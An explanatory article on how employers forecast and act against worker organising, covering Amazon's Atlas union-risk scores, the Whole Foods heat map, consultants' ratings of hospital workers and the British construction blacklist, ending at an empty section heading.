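# Anticipatory repression at work: how predicting worker dissent can deter organising

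## What is anticipatory repression at work?

Amazon used 2024 data to give its warehouse in Riverside, California, a score of 223 on a scale from 100 to 900, where lower scores mean a higher risk of union activity. *Amazon’s Organizing Map* (Press, 2026), an article on internal documents made public through a Canadian labour case, reports that the company placed Riverside among the sites that might be next to organise, rather than those where workers were already signing up for a union. Amazon says that the scoring system, Atlas, rates buildings and does not track individual employees, and it denies using the system to counter unions, according to Novara Media's *Amazon ‘Uses AI in Warehouses to Predict Whether Workers Will Join Unions’* (2026).

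Anticipatory repression prevents people from acting collectively, or makes it harder for them, before they have begun and because someone has forecast that they will. At work, the collective action may be a union, a strike or a joint petition, or just a few colleagues discussing their pay. The employer must both have a forecast and act because of it, so a score that changes no decision does not count. Nor does early action without a forecast, such as the warnings against unions that some American employers give every new recruit at induction, whatever the mood at the site. The term applies when a manager moves an outspoken worker to another shift, or brings in extra supervisors, because a low score suggests that workers may organise.

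By that test, the Riverside case is only half documented. According to Novara Media, Amazon's training material presents the scale as a guide to staffing, resource planning and steps to "mitigate risks". Amazon's response at Riverside after it saw the number is unknown. Press, citing the writer Benjamin Fong, notes that the documents don't explain how the company deploys its employee relations staff once it identifies a risk.

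Reactive repression comes after workers have started to organise. A typical example is firing the person who hands out membership cards. Another comes from Amazon's warehouse in Delta, British Columbia, where Press recounts that the union Unifor began organising in June 2023 and that the campaign became public that autumn. In February 2024 Amazon sent in managers from elsewhere in Canada and the United States, who sounded out workers one by one. The provincial labour board later found that the union campaign was a factor in sending them, and that Amazon had tried to enlarge the workforce to dilute the union's support. Sagan (2026) reported in *Documents reveal how Amazon managers are trained to spot union activity* that the board granted the union recognition without a vote in July 2025, and that Amazon has challenged the decision in court. The managers in Delta knew that a campaign existed,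 whereas those in Riverside, to judge by Amazon's own list, suspected that one might come.

Some early action by employers does not fit the word "repression" well. At a warehouse in Portland, also on Amazon's list of places that might be next, workers were complaining about the women's restrooms. If Amazon had repaired the restrooms because it feared a union, its forecast might have helped it head off collective action, but the workers would also have had better restrooms. Labour law restricts such improvements once a campaign is under way, and Amazon's training tells managers that they may not make promises, threaten or interrogate workers, or spy on them during that period. Still, a repair removes a reason to organise without making organising harder or riskier. The serious objection to forecasting is that it helps employers make organising harder or riskier for workers.

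### A term from the study of states

The idea comes from research on governments, where the more common name is preventive repression. Dragu and Przeworski (2018), in *Preventive Repression*, argue that authoritarian leaders stay in power primarily by using specialised security agencies to keep opponents from organising. Preventive repression is a slightly wider term than anticipatory repression, because a government can prevent dissent without predicting it, for example by banning all public meetings. The narrower term appears in work on prediction itself, such as *Seeing Protest Before It Happens* (2026), a conference abstract on China, Nigeria and the United States. It lists "anticipatory repression" as a keyword and reports preliminary signs that predictive monitoring is correlated with reduced mobilisation.

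Employers have no police or prisons, so applying the idea to them depends on a broad definition of repression. In an interview with the news outlet Meduza (2023), the sociologist Jennifer Earl preferred a definition that covers any action that makes organising harder or riskier, and pointed out that threats to society come from private entities as well as governments. An employer can easily make organising harder or riskier because it controls a worker's income and hours.

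"Repression" in this sense does not imply that anyone broke the law. Amazon's spokesman told Sagan that talking "openly, candidly and respectfully" about unions is legal, but a lawful conversation with a manager can still make a worker hesitate. The comparison with states has limits. A worker can leave a job more easily than a citizen can leave a country, and an employer has to keep the building running, which restricts how many people it can drive away.

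Campaigners use other terms for related practices. In *Who's Got the Power?*, a white paper for two American advocacy groups, Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) define "algorithmic unionbusting" as the use of workplace technology to identify, coerce or oust organisers. The term also covers reactive repression, in which an employer uses such technology against a union drive already in progress.

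### How workers form a union

A union drive is the period in which workers sign up colleagues to win recognition, which obliges the employer to negotiate with the union over pay and conditions. It starts when two or three people who trust each other compare complaints. They then approach others, usually one at a time and out of a supervisor's hearing. Organisers often draw up a "power map", a chart of the working and social ties in the workplace. Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026) stress in *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* that making one takes many one-on-one conversations.

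Workers then sign union cards, which state that they want the union to represent them. In the United States, workers who have signatures from at least 30% of the proposed bargaining unit (the group of employees for whom the union would negotiate) can petition the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, to hold an election. The union wins if it gets a majority of the valid ballots. In a proposed unit of 400 warehouse workers, 120 signatures are enough to petition for an election, and if 300 people cast valid ballots, the union needs 151 votes to win. An employer may also recognise a union voluntarily when a majority of workers have shown their support, and some do.

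The petition brings the drive into the open. Poydock, Wiggin and McNicholas (2026) report in *U.S. employers spend more than $1.5 billion annually on union avoidance* that the employer then has seven days to respond and often disputes who belongs in the bargaining unit, which gives it more time. Meanwhile, it typically steps up its own campaign with leaflets, meetings and private talks between supervisors and staff. Winning the vote may not lead to prompt bargaining. Workers at an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island, New York, voted for a union in 2022, but the Board did not order Amazon to bargain with them until 2026.

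Canada regulates most labour relations province by province, and five of its 11 jurisdictions let a labour board certify a union on cards alone. British Columbia is one of them, as Doorey (2025) explains in *How Three Simple Labor Laws Helped Unions Organize Amazon, UBER*. The province's threshold is 55%, or 220 cards in the warehouse of 400. More than 500 Uber drivers in Victoria unionised this way in July 2025, with little opposition from the company. At the Delta warehouse, the board instead imposed recognition as a remedy for Amazon's conduct, a step it had taken only 13 times in roughly the preceding decade.

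Doorey values card certification because it removes the fierce campaign before a vote. But it also moves the contest earlier, which gives employers more to gain from early warning. An American employer has the whole period between petition and ballot to change workers' minds, while an employer in British Columbia may not hear of a drive until the union already has a majority.

### Why the private stage is the most fragile

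In its first weeks, an organising drive depends on a few people who trust each other. If the employer fires one of five organisers, or moves two of them to the night shift, most of the conversations stop. The same dismissal after 150 people have signed cards does far less damage and may even anger undecided workers. Reiber and colleagues base their account on this, treating organising as building relationships and an employer's counter-organising as trying to stop those relationships from forming.

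Organisers often work in secret. "We had to be so covert until we filed for the election," an organiser for a health workers' union said of a two-year campaign in Capital & Main's *Inside the Secretive World of Union Busting* (2021). In the same article, the law professor Matthew Bodie observed that an effort can become so confidential that it starts to feel illicit, which may put off nervous colleagues. Forecasts weaken the protection that secrecy gives, because an employer can focus on a site before anyone there has revealed anything.

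Firing someone for organising is illegal in the United States, where federal law guarantees most private-sector workers the right to form a union, but workers still have reason to fear it. Many are employed "at will", meaning they can be dismissed for any reason or none, so a dispute over a firing depends on proving that the union was the real motive. That takes months and sometimes years. The National Labor Relations Board can order the employer to reinstate the worker and award lost pay, but it cannot impose a fine. Kate Bronfenbrenner, who directs labour education research at Cornell University, told Time magazine that the usual penalties amount to a slap on the wrist. Meanwhile, the worker has no wage, and a later ruling does not undo what the firing taught coworkers about the risk of organising.

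Capital & Main reports a calculation by Anna Stansbury of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who found that a typical business may have a financial incentive to fire a suspected organiser illegally if doing so cuts the probability of unionisation by as little as 0.15% to 2%. The calculation does not show how often such firings happen, and many employers obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable.

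The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that campaigns for stronger union rights, estimates that employers faced charges of violating federal law in 41.5% of union election campaigns and charges of coercive surveillance in almost 14%. These charges are accusations, and some fail. But the count covers only campaigns that reached an election, so it misses drives that collapsed during the private stage, when a firing does the most harm.

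Reiber and colleagues see this fear as a key reason why few private-sector workers in the US belong to a union, even though nearly half of American workers say they would vote for one. Retaliation can hardly be the only reason, because unions win recognition workplace by workplace, and a site where 45% of the staff want a union will normally not have one, even if its managers behave impeccably. The researchers disclose that their lead author took part in one of the three campaigns they studied, and that they did not seek the employers' side. Their account is good evidence of the methods employers use, but weaker evidence of how much those methods reduce membership.

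### The union avoidance industry

Employers usually get outside help to fight a union drive. They can hire firms and lawyers known in the trade as union avoidance consultants. Some talk to workers directly, while others write speeches and train supervisors. Poydock and colleagues, writing for the Economic Policy Institute, estimate that American employers spend roughly $1.7 billion a year on consultants and law firms to keep unions out.

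The researchers calculate the total in two parts. For consultants, they take an earlier estimate of $338 million a year for 2014 to 2017 and adjust it for inflation to $442 million. For law firms, they multiply the revenue of six large firms by the share of each firm's lawyers who work on labour relations, then halve the result to $282 million, assuming those lawyers spend half their time on other matters. Since the six firms handle 19.1% of the Board's cases, they scale this figure up to $1.48 billion for the whole country. Some consultants are lawyers whose fees appear in both parts, so the researchers drop half of the $442 million.

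The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that labour relations brought in half of those lawyers' revenue. If the share were a quarter, the law-firm part would fall to about $740 million and the total to just under $1 billion, which would still be a substantial business. The researchers consider one half conservative and suspect that it is too low for at least one of the six firms. Amazon accounted for more than $26 million of the consultants' reported receipts for 2025. In response to the estimate, the company told Fortune (2026) that it invests more than $1 billion a year in raising pay and lowering health costs for its American warehouse and transport staff.

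The consultant estimate omits the spending most relevant to anticipatory repression, which is what employers pay consultants for "positive employee relations" programmes. These include supervisor training, surveillance and suggestion schemes, and Poydock and colleagues say employers design them to "preempt, detect, and rapidly quash union organizing". Nobody has to report most of this work, because American disclosure rules exempt "advice" that involves no direct contact with employees. The public therefore knows least about the part of the industry that acts before an organising drive starts.

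### Three separate questions

People arguing about scores like Riverside's tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether employers forecast where workers will organise or which of them will lead, which company documents and sworn evidence can settle. The second is whether a forecast could keep people from joining a union or raising a complaint. Answering it requires tracing the steps from a number on a manager's screen to a worker who decides against signing, but a plausible account of those steps doesn't prove that they happened. The third is whether forecasting has actually kept workers from organising. Answering it requires comparing workplaces where employers forecast and acted with similar workplaces where they did not.

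The comparison is hard to make because successful prevention leaves little evidence. A warehouse where a forecast helped stop an organising drive in its second week has no petition or ballot on record, so from outside it looks the same as a warehouse where nobody wanted a union. At Riverside, workers have walked out three times since Amazon compiled its data, most recently on 2 September 2026. The walkouts fit the low score, but they would also fit a forecast that Amazon never acted on, or one that it acted on without success.

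## How do employers forecast union activity at a workplace?

An employer that wants to forecast a union drive can start with records it already keeps for other purposes. Payroll staff know when each worker joined and who has left, safety staff log injuries, human resources staff log complaints, and sensors track the building's temperature. Frerick and colleagues note that employers usually justify gathering these records by citing safety, theft, customer satisfaction or staff turnover. Employers would keep much of this information even if unions did not exist.

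To make the forecast, analysts link the records by site, so that the injuries, resignations and complaints at one warehouse appear in one row of a table. They decide how heavily each record should count, combine the records into a risk score for each site, and sort the sites into tiers. Managers then choose where to send people or money.

Two systems of this kind have become public. Whole Foods, the American grocery chain that Amazon owns, was using one in 2020, and Amazon described the other, Atlas, in documents from 2024. Both come from a single corporate group, so they are weak evidence of how common forecasting is among employers in general. Many companies monitor a campaign once it has begun, which requires no forecast. The meal-kit firm HelloFresh, for instance, reportedly tracked social media posts about its workers' union drive and flagged them as spam.

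### The Whole Foods heat map

In April 2020 Business Insider reported, based on internal documents and interviews with people who knew the tool, that Whole Foods was scoring all 510 of its stores for the risk that staff would form or join a union. According to Computer Weekly's *Amazon's Whole Foods uses heat mapping to track unionisation efforts*, the company used more than two dozen measures, grouped as "external risks", "store risks" and "team member sentiment". The Counter's *Amazon is monitoring Whole Foods union efforts with a high-tech heat map* (2020) describes an interactive map of the results that showed high-risk stores in bright red.

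The external measures concerned the area around a store. A forum copy of the Business Insider report, *Amazon-owned whole foods tracks employees with heat map tool*, mentions the size of the local union membership, the distance in miles to the nearest union, the number of charges alleging labour law violations, and a log of earlier organising incidents. Whole Foods added the local unemployment rate and the share of families below the poverty line. Distance might matter because an organiser with an office nearby can meet workers after a shift, and size might matter because a large local union has more staff to send. Unemployment probably matters because workers who would struggle to find another job are more afraid to risk the one they have. Poverty could make organising more or less likely, because a poor household has more to gain from a pay rise but also more to lose from a dismissal.

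Whole Foods looked at each store's average pay, total sales, turnover, "diversity index", calls to the human resources tipline and safety violations on record with federal inspectors. Stores at higher risk of unionising had lower pay and higher sales, according to the passage of the report quoted in *Solidarity and diversity* (2020), a post on the forum MetaFilter. Staff may resent working hard in a busy store and seeing the money come in while earning less than colleagues elsewhere. Tipline calls are more ambiguous, because many calls may mean that a store has many problems, but staff who don't trust the tipline may not call at all.

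The diversity index attracted the most criticism. Thalen reported in *Whole Foods using ‘heat map tool’ to track potential unionization at stores* that the company's data appeared to suggest that stores with less racial and ethnic diversity were more likely to unionise. Colleagues from similar backgrounds may come to trust each other sooner, or the less diverse stores may have differed in some other way, such as region or local politics, with diversity having no influence of its own. Either way, the measure gave managers a reason to consider a store's racial mix when thinking about unions, though there is no public evidence that anyone at Whole Foods hired or moved staff on that basis.

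Linking these records is simple. The company's own figures carry a store number, and an employer can use the store's address to look up the local unemployment rate or the distance to a union office. This stage doesn't require workers' names, because monthly counts of resignations or tipline calls are enough.

### How weights turn records into a score

Gizmodo noted at the time that Amazon did not comment on how Whole Foods combined its measures. The usual method is to put every measure on a common scale, weight each one by its importance, and add the results. The choice of weights can determine which workplace appears most likely to see union activity.

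Suppose an analyst rates two stores on two measures, each from 0 for no concern to 1 for the worst in the chain. Store A has many tipline calls (0.9), but the nearest union office is far away (0.1). Store B has few calls (0.2) and a union office nearby (0.9). If the analyst gives calls a weight of 0.6 and distance a weight of 0.4, store A looks riskier, with a risk of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 against 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48 for store B. If the weights are swapped, store A drops to 0.42 and store B rises to 0.62, so head office would send its people to store B instead, even though nothing has changed at either store.

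An analyst can set the weights by judgement, asking experienced managers what they have seen before a drive, or estimate them statistically, by checking which measures were high at sites where workers later organised. The statistical method needs many past cases, and in 2020 there were hardly any. An article from that year, republished by Rutgers University's labour school, noted that no union had ever succeeded in organising any of Amazon's workforce in the United States. WHYY's *Center City Whole Foods workers vote in favor of unionizing* reports that workers at a Whole Foods store in Philadelphia voted to unionise, but only in January 2025. Forecasters could instead use more common events, such as petitions, walkouts or complaints to the labour board, but the model would then predict unrest, which often doesn't lead to a union.

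Whether the heat map ever placed the Philadelphia store in red, or whether Whole Foods was still using it by then, is not public.

### Amazon's own tools in 2020

Amazon was working on something similar for its wider business. In a February 2020 memo obtained by Recode, Amazon staff described software to analyse and map information about unions. Around half of the software's roughly 40 data points concerned unions or staff issues, according to the Recode article, which Rutgers republished. That September, Amazon advertised for two data analysts whose duties would include reporting on union activity, then took the adverts down, according to TWinFM's *Emotion Detection Analysis*.

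Two months later the news outlet Vice published leaked reports from Amazon's security staff. The Counter's *Leaked internal reports shed light on Amazon’s worker surveillance tactics* recounts that Amazon's analysts were following union organising across Europe, and that the company had hired operatives from Pinkerton, a detective agency notorious for union busting, to investigate managers in Poland undercover. According to the Vice article, as reposted by Black Agenda Report, Amazon's security centre circulated the exact date, time and place of each strike or leafleting session, the source of the information and the number of people who took part. In some cases it also gave the turnout as a share of those expected.

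Forecasters need a record like that of past events, because without a dated list for each site, nobody can check which measures changed before an event. Atlas also relies on a log of events, but Amazon has not said whether the security centre's updates went into Atlas.

### What goes into Atlas

The description of Atlas comes from an appendix to the documents in the Canadian labour case, which appear to be training material for managers. Breese (2026) examined them for openDemocracy, a British news site, and reports in *Amazon uses AI to monitor union risk in UK warehouses* that Amazon uses the tool to estimate how likely staff in the United States, Canada and Britain are to form a union, stage a sit-in or take part in other "disruptive labour events".

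Amazon says it uses "hundreds of data points", which could mean hundreds of different measures or a dozen measures recorded every month for two years (288 readings). Journalists have so far named about a dozen kinds of record. *Amazon Is Deploying AI to Spy on Its Workers and Bust Unions* (Rosenblum, 2026) has the fullest list. Rosenblum is an open critic of Amazon, but the article's account of the scores and tiers agrees with Breese's. Amazon has not explained why it chose each input, so the second and third columns below are inferences.

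| Record in Atlas | What it could reveal about a site | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on Voice of the Associate, Amazon's internal feedback board | Which complaints recur and how many colleagues share them | A busy board may mean that staff expect managers to answer |
| Replies to the questions Amazon puts to workers each day | A fall in morale before anybody complains | Workers may give the reply they think is safe |
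| Reddit posts | Complaints that workers will not make on a company system | The person posting may not work there |
| Injuries, from first aid to serious harm | Dangerous work, a common reason to organise | Some sites report minor injuries more fully than others |
| Temperatures inside and outside | Heat or cold that staff have to work in | A heatwave affects every site in a region at once |
| Turnover and length of service | Discontent, or a settled workforce whose members know each other | People who quit in anger are no longer there to sign a card |
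| Training that staff have completed | A short-staffed or badly run site | Gaps may come from poor record-keeping |
| Local minimum wage and economy | How Amazon's pay compares with other jobs nearby | The same figures apply to calm and restless sites in one town |
| Union activity at workplaces nearby, and past industrial action | Local example and experience | A defeat may discourage people |

Forecasters cannot decide by common sense alone how to weight factors such as turnover. A warehouse that loses half its staff every year probably has unhappy workers, so high turnover might be a warning sign of union activity. But organisers rely on trust, which takes time to develop, so low turnover might be the stronger sign, particularly if complaints are also rising.

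Most of the records in the table are numbers that Amazon can add up directly. Posts are text, so Amazon uses AI to pick out phrases and "common keywords". Such software can group messages that mention fans, heat or water, and report that complaints about temperature at a site have tripled in a month. According to Rosenblum, Atlas also factors in how many colleagues respond to a comment, and whether their responses are positive, negative or neutral. A post about broken fans that 60 people upvote would then count for more than a post that everyone ignores, even though clicking was the only risk those 60 people took.

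Amazon's list of keywords is not public, but a planned chat app for its staff gives an idea of the words it has thought worth detecting. The app, which The Intercept reported on in 2022 and Frerick and colleagues describe, would have blocked messages containing words such as "union", "grievance" and "pay raise". It was a separate product, and would have suppressed messages rather than analysed them.

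The stated purpose of the text analysis is "to understand the tenor of the discussion at the site level", but Amazon also tells managers that the analysis lets them take a "deep dive into the worker population driving the discussion". That population might be a night shift, a loading dock or, in a small department, four people whom any supervisor could name. The same training documents ask managers to get to know "informal leaders", the workers who influence their colleagues, although no public evidence connects that instruction to Atlas.

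Finally, Atlas uses records of workers' organising. When managers notice such activity, Amazon records it as an "employee relations event" and gives it a severity rating. High-severity events include workers signing union cards, delegations bringing demands to management, protests, sickouts (in which staff call in sick together) and work stoppages. A card signature differs from every record in the table because it means that the drive has already started, so Atlas is then detecting a union drive as well as forecasting one.

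### From score to tier

The records combine into a "labour score" for each site, on the 100-to-900 scale that put Riverside near the risky end. The appendix describes higher scores as "better", as with credit scores, so low scores mark the riskier sites. Whole Foods' scores ran in the same direction.

Amazon then sorts the sites into five tiers, from Tier 5 ("no immediate perceived risk") to Tier 1 ("future activity is imminent"). The documents place 16 warehouses in Tier 1, including two in Britain, one in Sutton Coldfield and one near Coventry. Garfield Hylton, a GMB union member at the Coventry warehouse, told Breese that he had long known Amazon tracks every item he scans. He learned from the union that the company was apparently also monitoring the mood of the whole building.

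Coventry is a poor test of the model's ability to predict union activity. Workers there held the first formal strike against Amazon in Britain in January 2023, and the GMB lost a recognition ballot at the site by 28 votes in July 2024. Managers could have put Coventry in Tier 1 from news reports alone. The same is true of the Delta warehouse, where Unifor's campaign was already public. Sagan, who saw the documents, describes Tier 1 as sites where union activity seems well under way.

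Amazon's forecasting happens in Tier 2, which Sagan describes as sites where the company had noticed possible precursors, such as a spike in negative messages on the feedback board and on Reddit. Riverside is in this tier. An employer who acts on a Tier 2 listing comes much closer to anticipatory repression, or to timely management, than one who responds to a strike. According to Rosenblum, Amazon's employee relations staff concentrate on Tiers 1 and 2.

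Amazon also tracks changes from month to month. Rosenblum gives the example of LDJ5, a parcel-sorting centre on Staten Island, across the street from the warehouse whose workers voted for a union in 2022. Amazon's spreadsheet listed the leading concerns at LDJ5 as bathroom breaks, equipment, rest breaks, management and temperature. It also had a note that "internal activists" were organising, and a bright red box labelled "Risk Increase". Such trends can be useful because a site whose score drops quickly may need attention sooner than one that has always scored badly. But a hot July or a single popular post could also lower a score for a month, so managers would need to know how much scores usually vary before reacting to a change.

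### What Amazon does with the score

Amazon's training material lists uses for the scale such as staffing and resource planning, which could mean adding a safety inspector or someone to argue against the union.

The most concrete evidence of a response concerns four of the 16 Tier 1 sites. Rosenblum writes that the spreadsheet rated the threat of union activity at these sites high enough to justify sending in a "rapid response" team, staff who travel between Amazon sites where workers are organising. This connects a ranking to a decision about deploying staff, a link no one has shown for Whole Foods. But organising had largely begun at Tier 1 sites, so the teams' arrival would mostly count as reactive. The documents contain no comparable detail on Tier 2 sites such as Riverside, and a note that a team is justified does not establish whether its members came or what they did.

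Unions will find staffing the most suspicious of these uses, given the labour board's finding about the enlarged workforce in Delta. In Coventry, the GMB and the legal campaign group Foxglove accuse Amazon of "dirty tricks" before the ballot, including mass hiring. Both sites were in Tier 1, but this does not show that Atlas prompted the hiring, because the union was campaigning openly in both places and Amazon did not need a score to know that.

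The score's accuracy is unknown. In principle, Amazon could easily measure it by taking one month's scores, waiting a year, and counting how many low-scoring sites had a union drive (the hits), how many did not (the false positives), and how many drives began at sites that had looked safe. Neither Amazon nor Whole Foods has published such figures. They have not published their weights either, so outsiders cannot run the test or tell whether injuries count for more than Reddit.

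Acting on a forecast also makes its accuracy harder to measure. If Amazon sends managers to ten Tier 2 sites and no union drive follows at eight of them, the forecast may have been wrong about those eight, or the managers may have prevented drives there. To tell which, the company would have to leave some of its low-scoring sites alone, which executives who believed in the score would be reluctant to do. The people who run such a system may therefore not know how accurate it is, and may trust it too much because they take each year without a drive as proof that it works.

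### Why employers say they do it

Whole Foods explained on the map that identifying stores early would let it direct resources to the "highest need locations" and deal with challenges before they grew. Computer Weekly said it was unclear what kind of resources the stores received. Responding to the 2020 report in a statement quoted by Moguldom, Whole Foods said it recognised its workers' right to decide whether union representation was right for them. It added that an "overwhelming majority" preferred a direct relationship with the company, and pointed to its open-door policy, benefits and starting wage of at least $15 an hour.

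Amazon defends Atlas by pointing out that it rates buildings rather than people. A spokesperson told Breese that Amazon does not monitor what individual workers think, whether they belong to a union, or any other personal data. The spokesperson rejected the suggestion that Atlas monitors dissent, and said it is meant to show where workers need more support and to make sure that Amazon deals with the issues they raise. In 2020, Amazon similarly told the BBC that it respected the right to join a union without fear of retaliation and placed "enormous value" on daily conversations with each worker.

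Forecasting unrest can have legitimate uses. An executive responsible for hundreds of buildings cannot visit them all, and a system that flags the one with rising injuries and failing air conditioning could get the air conditioning fixed. Workers who post about it on the feedback board presumably want somebody to read the post. A company that delivers parcels on a deadline also has an ordinary commercial interest in knowing where a stoppage is likely, as it would with a snowstorm. A score for a building of 2,000 people is much less intrusive than a file on each of them.

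A building-level score does not necessarily protect individual privacy, though. It is made from what individual people wrote, clicked and suffered, and averaging does not prevent a manager from looking at the underlying posts. Amazon's statement could be accurate about what Atlas produces and still leave open how much of the underlying data a manager can see.

The inputs a company chooses are better evidence of a tool's purpose than either side's description. Injuries, heat, turnover and complaints belong in any tool for finding unhappy workplaces. Distance to a union office has no bearing on a store's conditions or how much support its staff need, so it is useful only for predicting whether discontent will turn into a union. Whole Foods stated that its map was "designed to identify stores at risk of unionisation". Atlas includes union activity at neighbouring workplaces, and Amazon rates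 signing a union card as a high-severity event, alongside a work stoppage. Michael Newman, a partner at the London law firm Leigh Day, told Breese that calling higher scores "better" makes it clear that the company thinks "the union is bad".

Unions can forecast too, but they lack the employer's data. Organisers have limited staff, so they choose their targets, and they can also use mapping tools. Computer Weekly describes the Dual Power Map, on which the group Black Socialists in America plotted strikes and mutual aid projects during the pandemic so that others could support them. A founder of the group, known as Z, rejected the comparison with Whole Foods' tool, because the group's map covered efforts already out in the open, whereas Whole Foods had built a secret tool to stop efforts before they could begin. A union can look up a warehouse's address and the local minimum wage, but it cannot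 see the replies to the daily questions, the injury log or last month's resignations.

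## Can individual organisers be predicted, and how often would the prediction be wrong?

Employers can score a building without knowing anyone's name, but individual workers decide whether to sign a card or vote for a union. The consultants whom employers hire to defeat unions rate workers one by one. The clearest evidence comes from two hospitals near Seattle, where staff of Conifer Health Solutions voted in July 2019 on joining a union. IRI Consultants, a union avoidance firm, had helped run Conifer's campaign against the union. In January 2021 Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported on a leaked spreadsheet about 83 of the workers.

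### IRI's files on hospital workers

The consultants noted each worker's temperament, ethnicity, family background, finances, health, spouse's job, disciplinary history and involvement with the union. They called one worker "lazy" and "money oriented" and another "fabulous". A third was a single mother whose rent had gone up, who could not afford union dues and who "will do whatever friends do".

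The consultants then rated each worker from one to five and revised the ratings during the campaign. A one meant an organiser who was recruiting colleagues, had joined a picket or had appeared in a union flyer. A five meant someone who argued against the union in public, for a reason that a second source had confirmed. To rate the workers in between, the consultants relied on managers' impressions and on what they saw at compulsory meetings. A consultant who had worked for IRI told Motherboard that the questions people asked, and who nodded along, showed who had been to a union meeting. The files also included suggestions for winning over undecided workers, such as talking to some about dues and to others about seniority.

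Much of this is record-keeping rather than prediction. A worker who has appeared in a union flyer has already organised, and everybody at the hospitals knew about the drive. The consultants' forecasts were guesses about how the quieter workers would vote. A source familiar with the firm told Motherboard that IRI and its competitors compile such files for all their clients, and Celine McNicholas of the Economic Policy Institute called the practice standard. Google, which hired IRI in 2019, denied that it or any consultant working for it had collected personal data on its staff or ranked them by their likelihood of joining a union.

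The Conifer forecast is unusual because outsiders can check it. The consultants predicted that 58% of the eligible workers would support the union. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) case record *Conifer Revenue Cycle Solutions, LLC d/b/a Conifer Health Solutions* (2019) gives the official count at the Tacoma hospital as 32 votes to 26 for the union. A second NLRB record of the same name (2019) gives 11 to 4 at the smaller hospital, in Enumclaw. The combined vote was 43 to 30, or 59% for the union.

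A forecast of the total can be accurate even when many individual ratings are wrong, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. If the consultants had mistaken ten union voters for opponents and ten opponents for union voters, they would still have predicted 43 votes, but they would have been wrong about 20 of the 73 people who voted. Nobody can find out how many they got wrong, because the ballot was secret. The forecast did not help Conifer to win, though Conifer came close in Tacoma, where the vote would have been a tie if three people had changed sides.

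Correct ratings also go out of date. In March 2024 workers at the Tacoma hospital voted 38 to 8 against keeping the union, according to the NLRB's *Conifer Revenue Cycle Solutions, LLC d/b/a Conifer St. Joseph Medical Center* (2024). Presumably some of the 2019 voters had left by then and others had changed their minds. An employer still relying on the old files would have misjudged many of the staff.

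### Claims by software vendors

IRI's consultants watched people for weeks to rate them. Software could in principle rate every employee continuously, including at sites where nobody has mentioned a union. HR Brew's *How companies use predictive analytics to get ahead of union drives* (2021) reported that vendors such as Perceptyx, which sells staff surveys and analysis, in some cases "create a vulnerability score for each employee". It did not name an employer that had received such scores or report how often they were right. Frerick and colleagues, citing an earlier press report and a Perceptyx blog post, describe tools that combine survey answers with sales, productivity and ethnicity data to predict which locations, teams and individuals are more likely to organise.

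This evidence is thin. It supports the claim that people in the trade talked about scoring individuals, and some employers quite possibly bought such scores, but none of it is comparable to IRI's spreadsheet. Matt Antonek, a consultant who told HR Brew that he had made heat maps himself, was talking about whether a store was "healthy or unhealthy", which is a judgement about a workplace rather than an individual.

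Some predictions use information from before a person is hired. HR Brew also describes personality indexes, in which an employer uses applicants' pre-hire tests to rank people by their attitude to raising concerns with a supervisor or reporting a colleague's conduct. Frerick and colleagues mention a HireRight product that was meant to predict from applicants' social media whether they would become whistleblowers. Whistleblowing and organising are different, but an employer who screens out whistleblowers will probably lose some organisers too.

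HelloFresh's monitoring of social media is well documented, but it was hardly a forecast. VICE's *Internal Slacks Show HelloFresh Is Controlling Talk of Unionization* reproduced messages from the autumn of 2021, when more than 1,000 workers at two warehouses were deciding whether to join the union Unite Here. A social media strategist asked colleagues to flag any posts by people who said they were employees. One colleague had seen one or two but had not verified them, and suspected that the union had written them. In one week the team counted 136 tweets, retweets and mentions of the union, 54 of them from Unite Here. The published messages don't show anyone matching a post to a personnel file. HelloFresh said that it used its official accounts to handle comments properly and correct misinformation, and that it respected its employees' right to vote either way.

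The episode shows that collecting posts is far from identifying organisers. Most of the 136 posts came from the union, customers or people whom nobody at HelloFresh could identify.

### The British construction blacklist

The fullest record of employers acting on forecasts about named workers predates this software. After a national building strike in the early 1970s, a group of British construction companies began to pool information on workers they considered disruptive. They kept it with the Economic League, founded in 1919 to fight what its members saw as subversion. When the League closed in 1993, the companies set up the Consulting Association to continue this work. Its chief officer, Ian Kerr, who had worked for the League since 1969, ran it using a card index.

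The Scottish Affairs Committee's *Blacklisting in Employment* (2013), a report by British members of parliament, describes how a check worked. A company with, say, 50 applicants for 20 jobs faxed their names to Kerr's office. If none had a card, the office telephoned to say "All clear". If one did, it said "All clear, except" and gave the name, but told the personnel clerk nothing more. Kerr then read the card to one senior person at the company, usually at the level of a human resources director, who decided what to do. Companies paid an annual fee, initially £3,500, plus £1 to £2.20 per name. Skanska estimated from its invoices that it had made about 66,000 checks.

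At some point, 43 companies or divisions of companies subscribed to the blacklist, and its index held about 3,200 names. Its purpose was to predict how a worker would behave on a site where he had not yet worked. According to one card, the subject's support for the left-wing politician Tony Benn meant that he "could be a future source of trouble". A company that turned such a man away, or hired him and watched him, was acting on a forecast, which makes the blacklist a clear case of anticipatory repression.

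The companies disagreed. Mike Peasland of Balfour Beatty told the committee that unlawful acts had been causing huge disruption on its sites, and that the service had seemed a way to prevent them. Kerr pointed out that a card did not automatically exclude anybody, since some companies would decide the information was old or minor and hire the man. The committee accepted that practice varied, but dismissed the conclusion that this was not a blacklist as "evasive wordplay". According to one card, seven companies declined to employ the same man between 2001 and 2008.

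An article in The Guardian in June 2008 led the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, to Kerr's premises in Droitwich. Its officers raided them in February 2009 and took the index. A court fined Kerr £5,000, which the construction company Sir Robert McAlpine paid. Finding the people on the cards took much longer. About 2,400 people phoned the regulator to ask whether they were listed, and it positively identified 198. The Construction Index's *Information Commissioner reaches out to blacklist victims* (2013) reported that the regulator wrote to some 1,200 others only in November 2013, using addresses from the benefits department.

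The companies settled in 2016, shortly before a trial, and apologised in open court. According to Leigh Day's *Blacklisted workers win compensation and apology from construction companies* (2016), from a law firm that represented some of the workers, the companies acknowledged that people had lost work because of the list. Of the 3,213 people named, 771 received settlements, which the firm says ranged from £10,000 to £200,000. The total was about £75 million, but GMB's *Apology for blacklisted workers* (2016), a statement by one of the unions involved, estimates that legal costs made up £25 million of that, which leaves an average of roughly £65,000 for each person who settled.

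### From a building to a person

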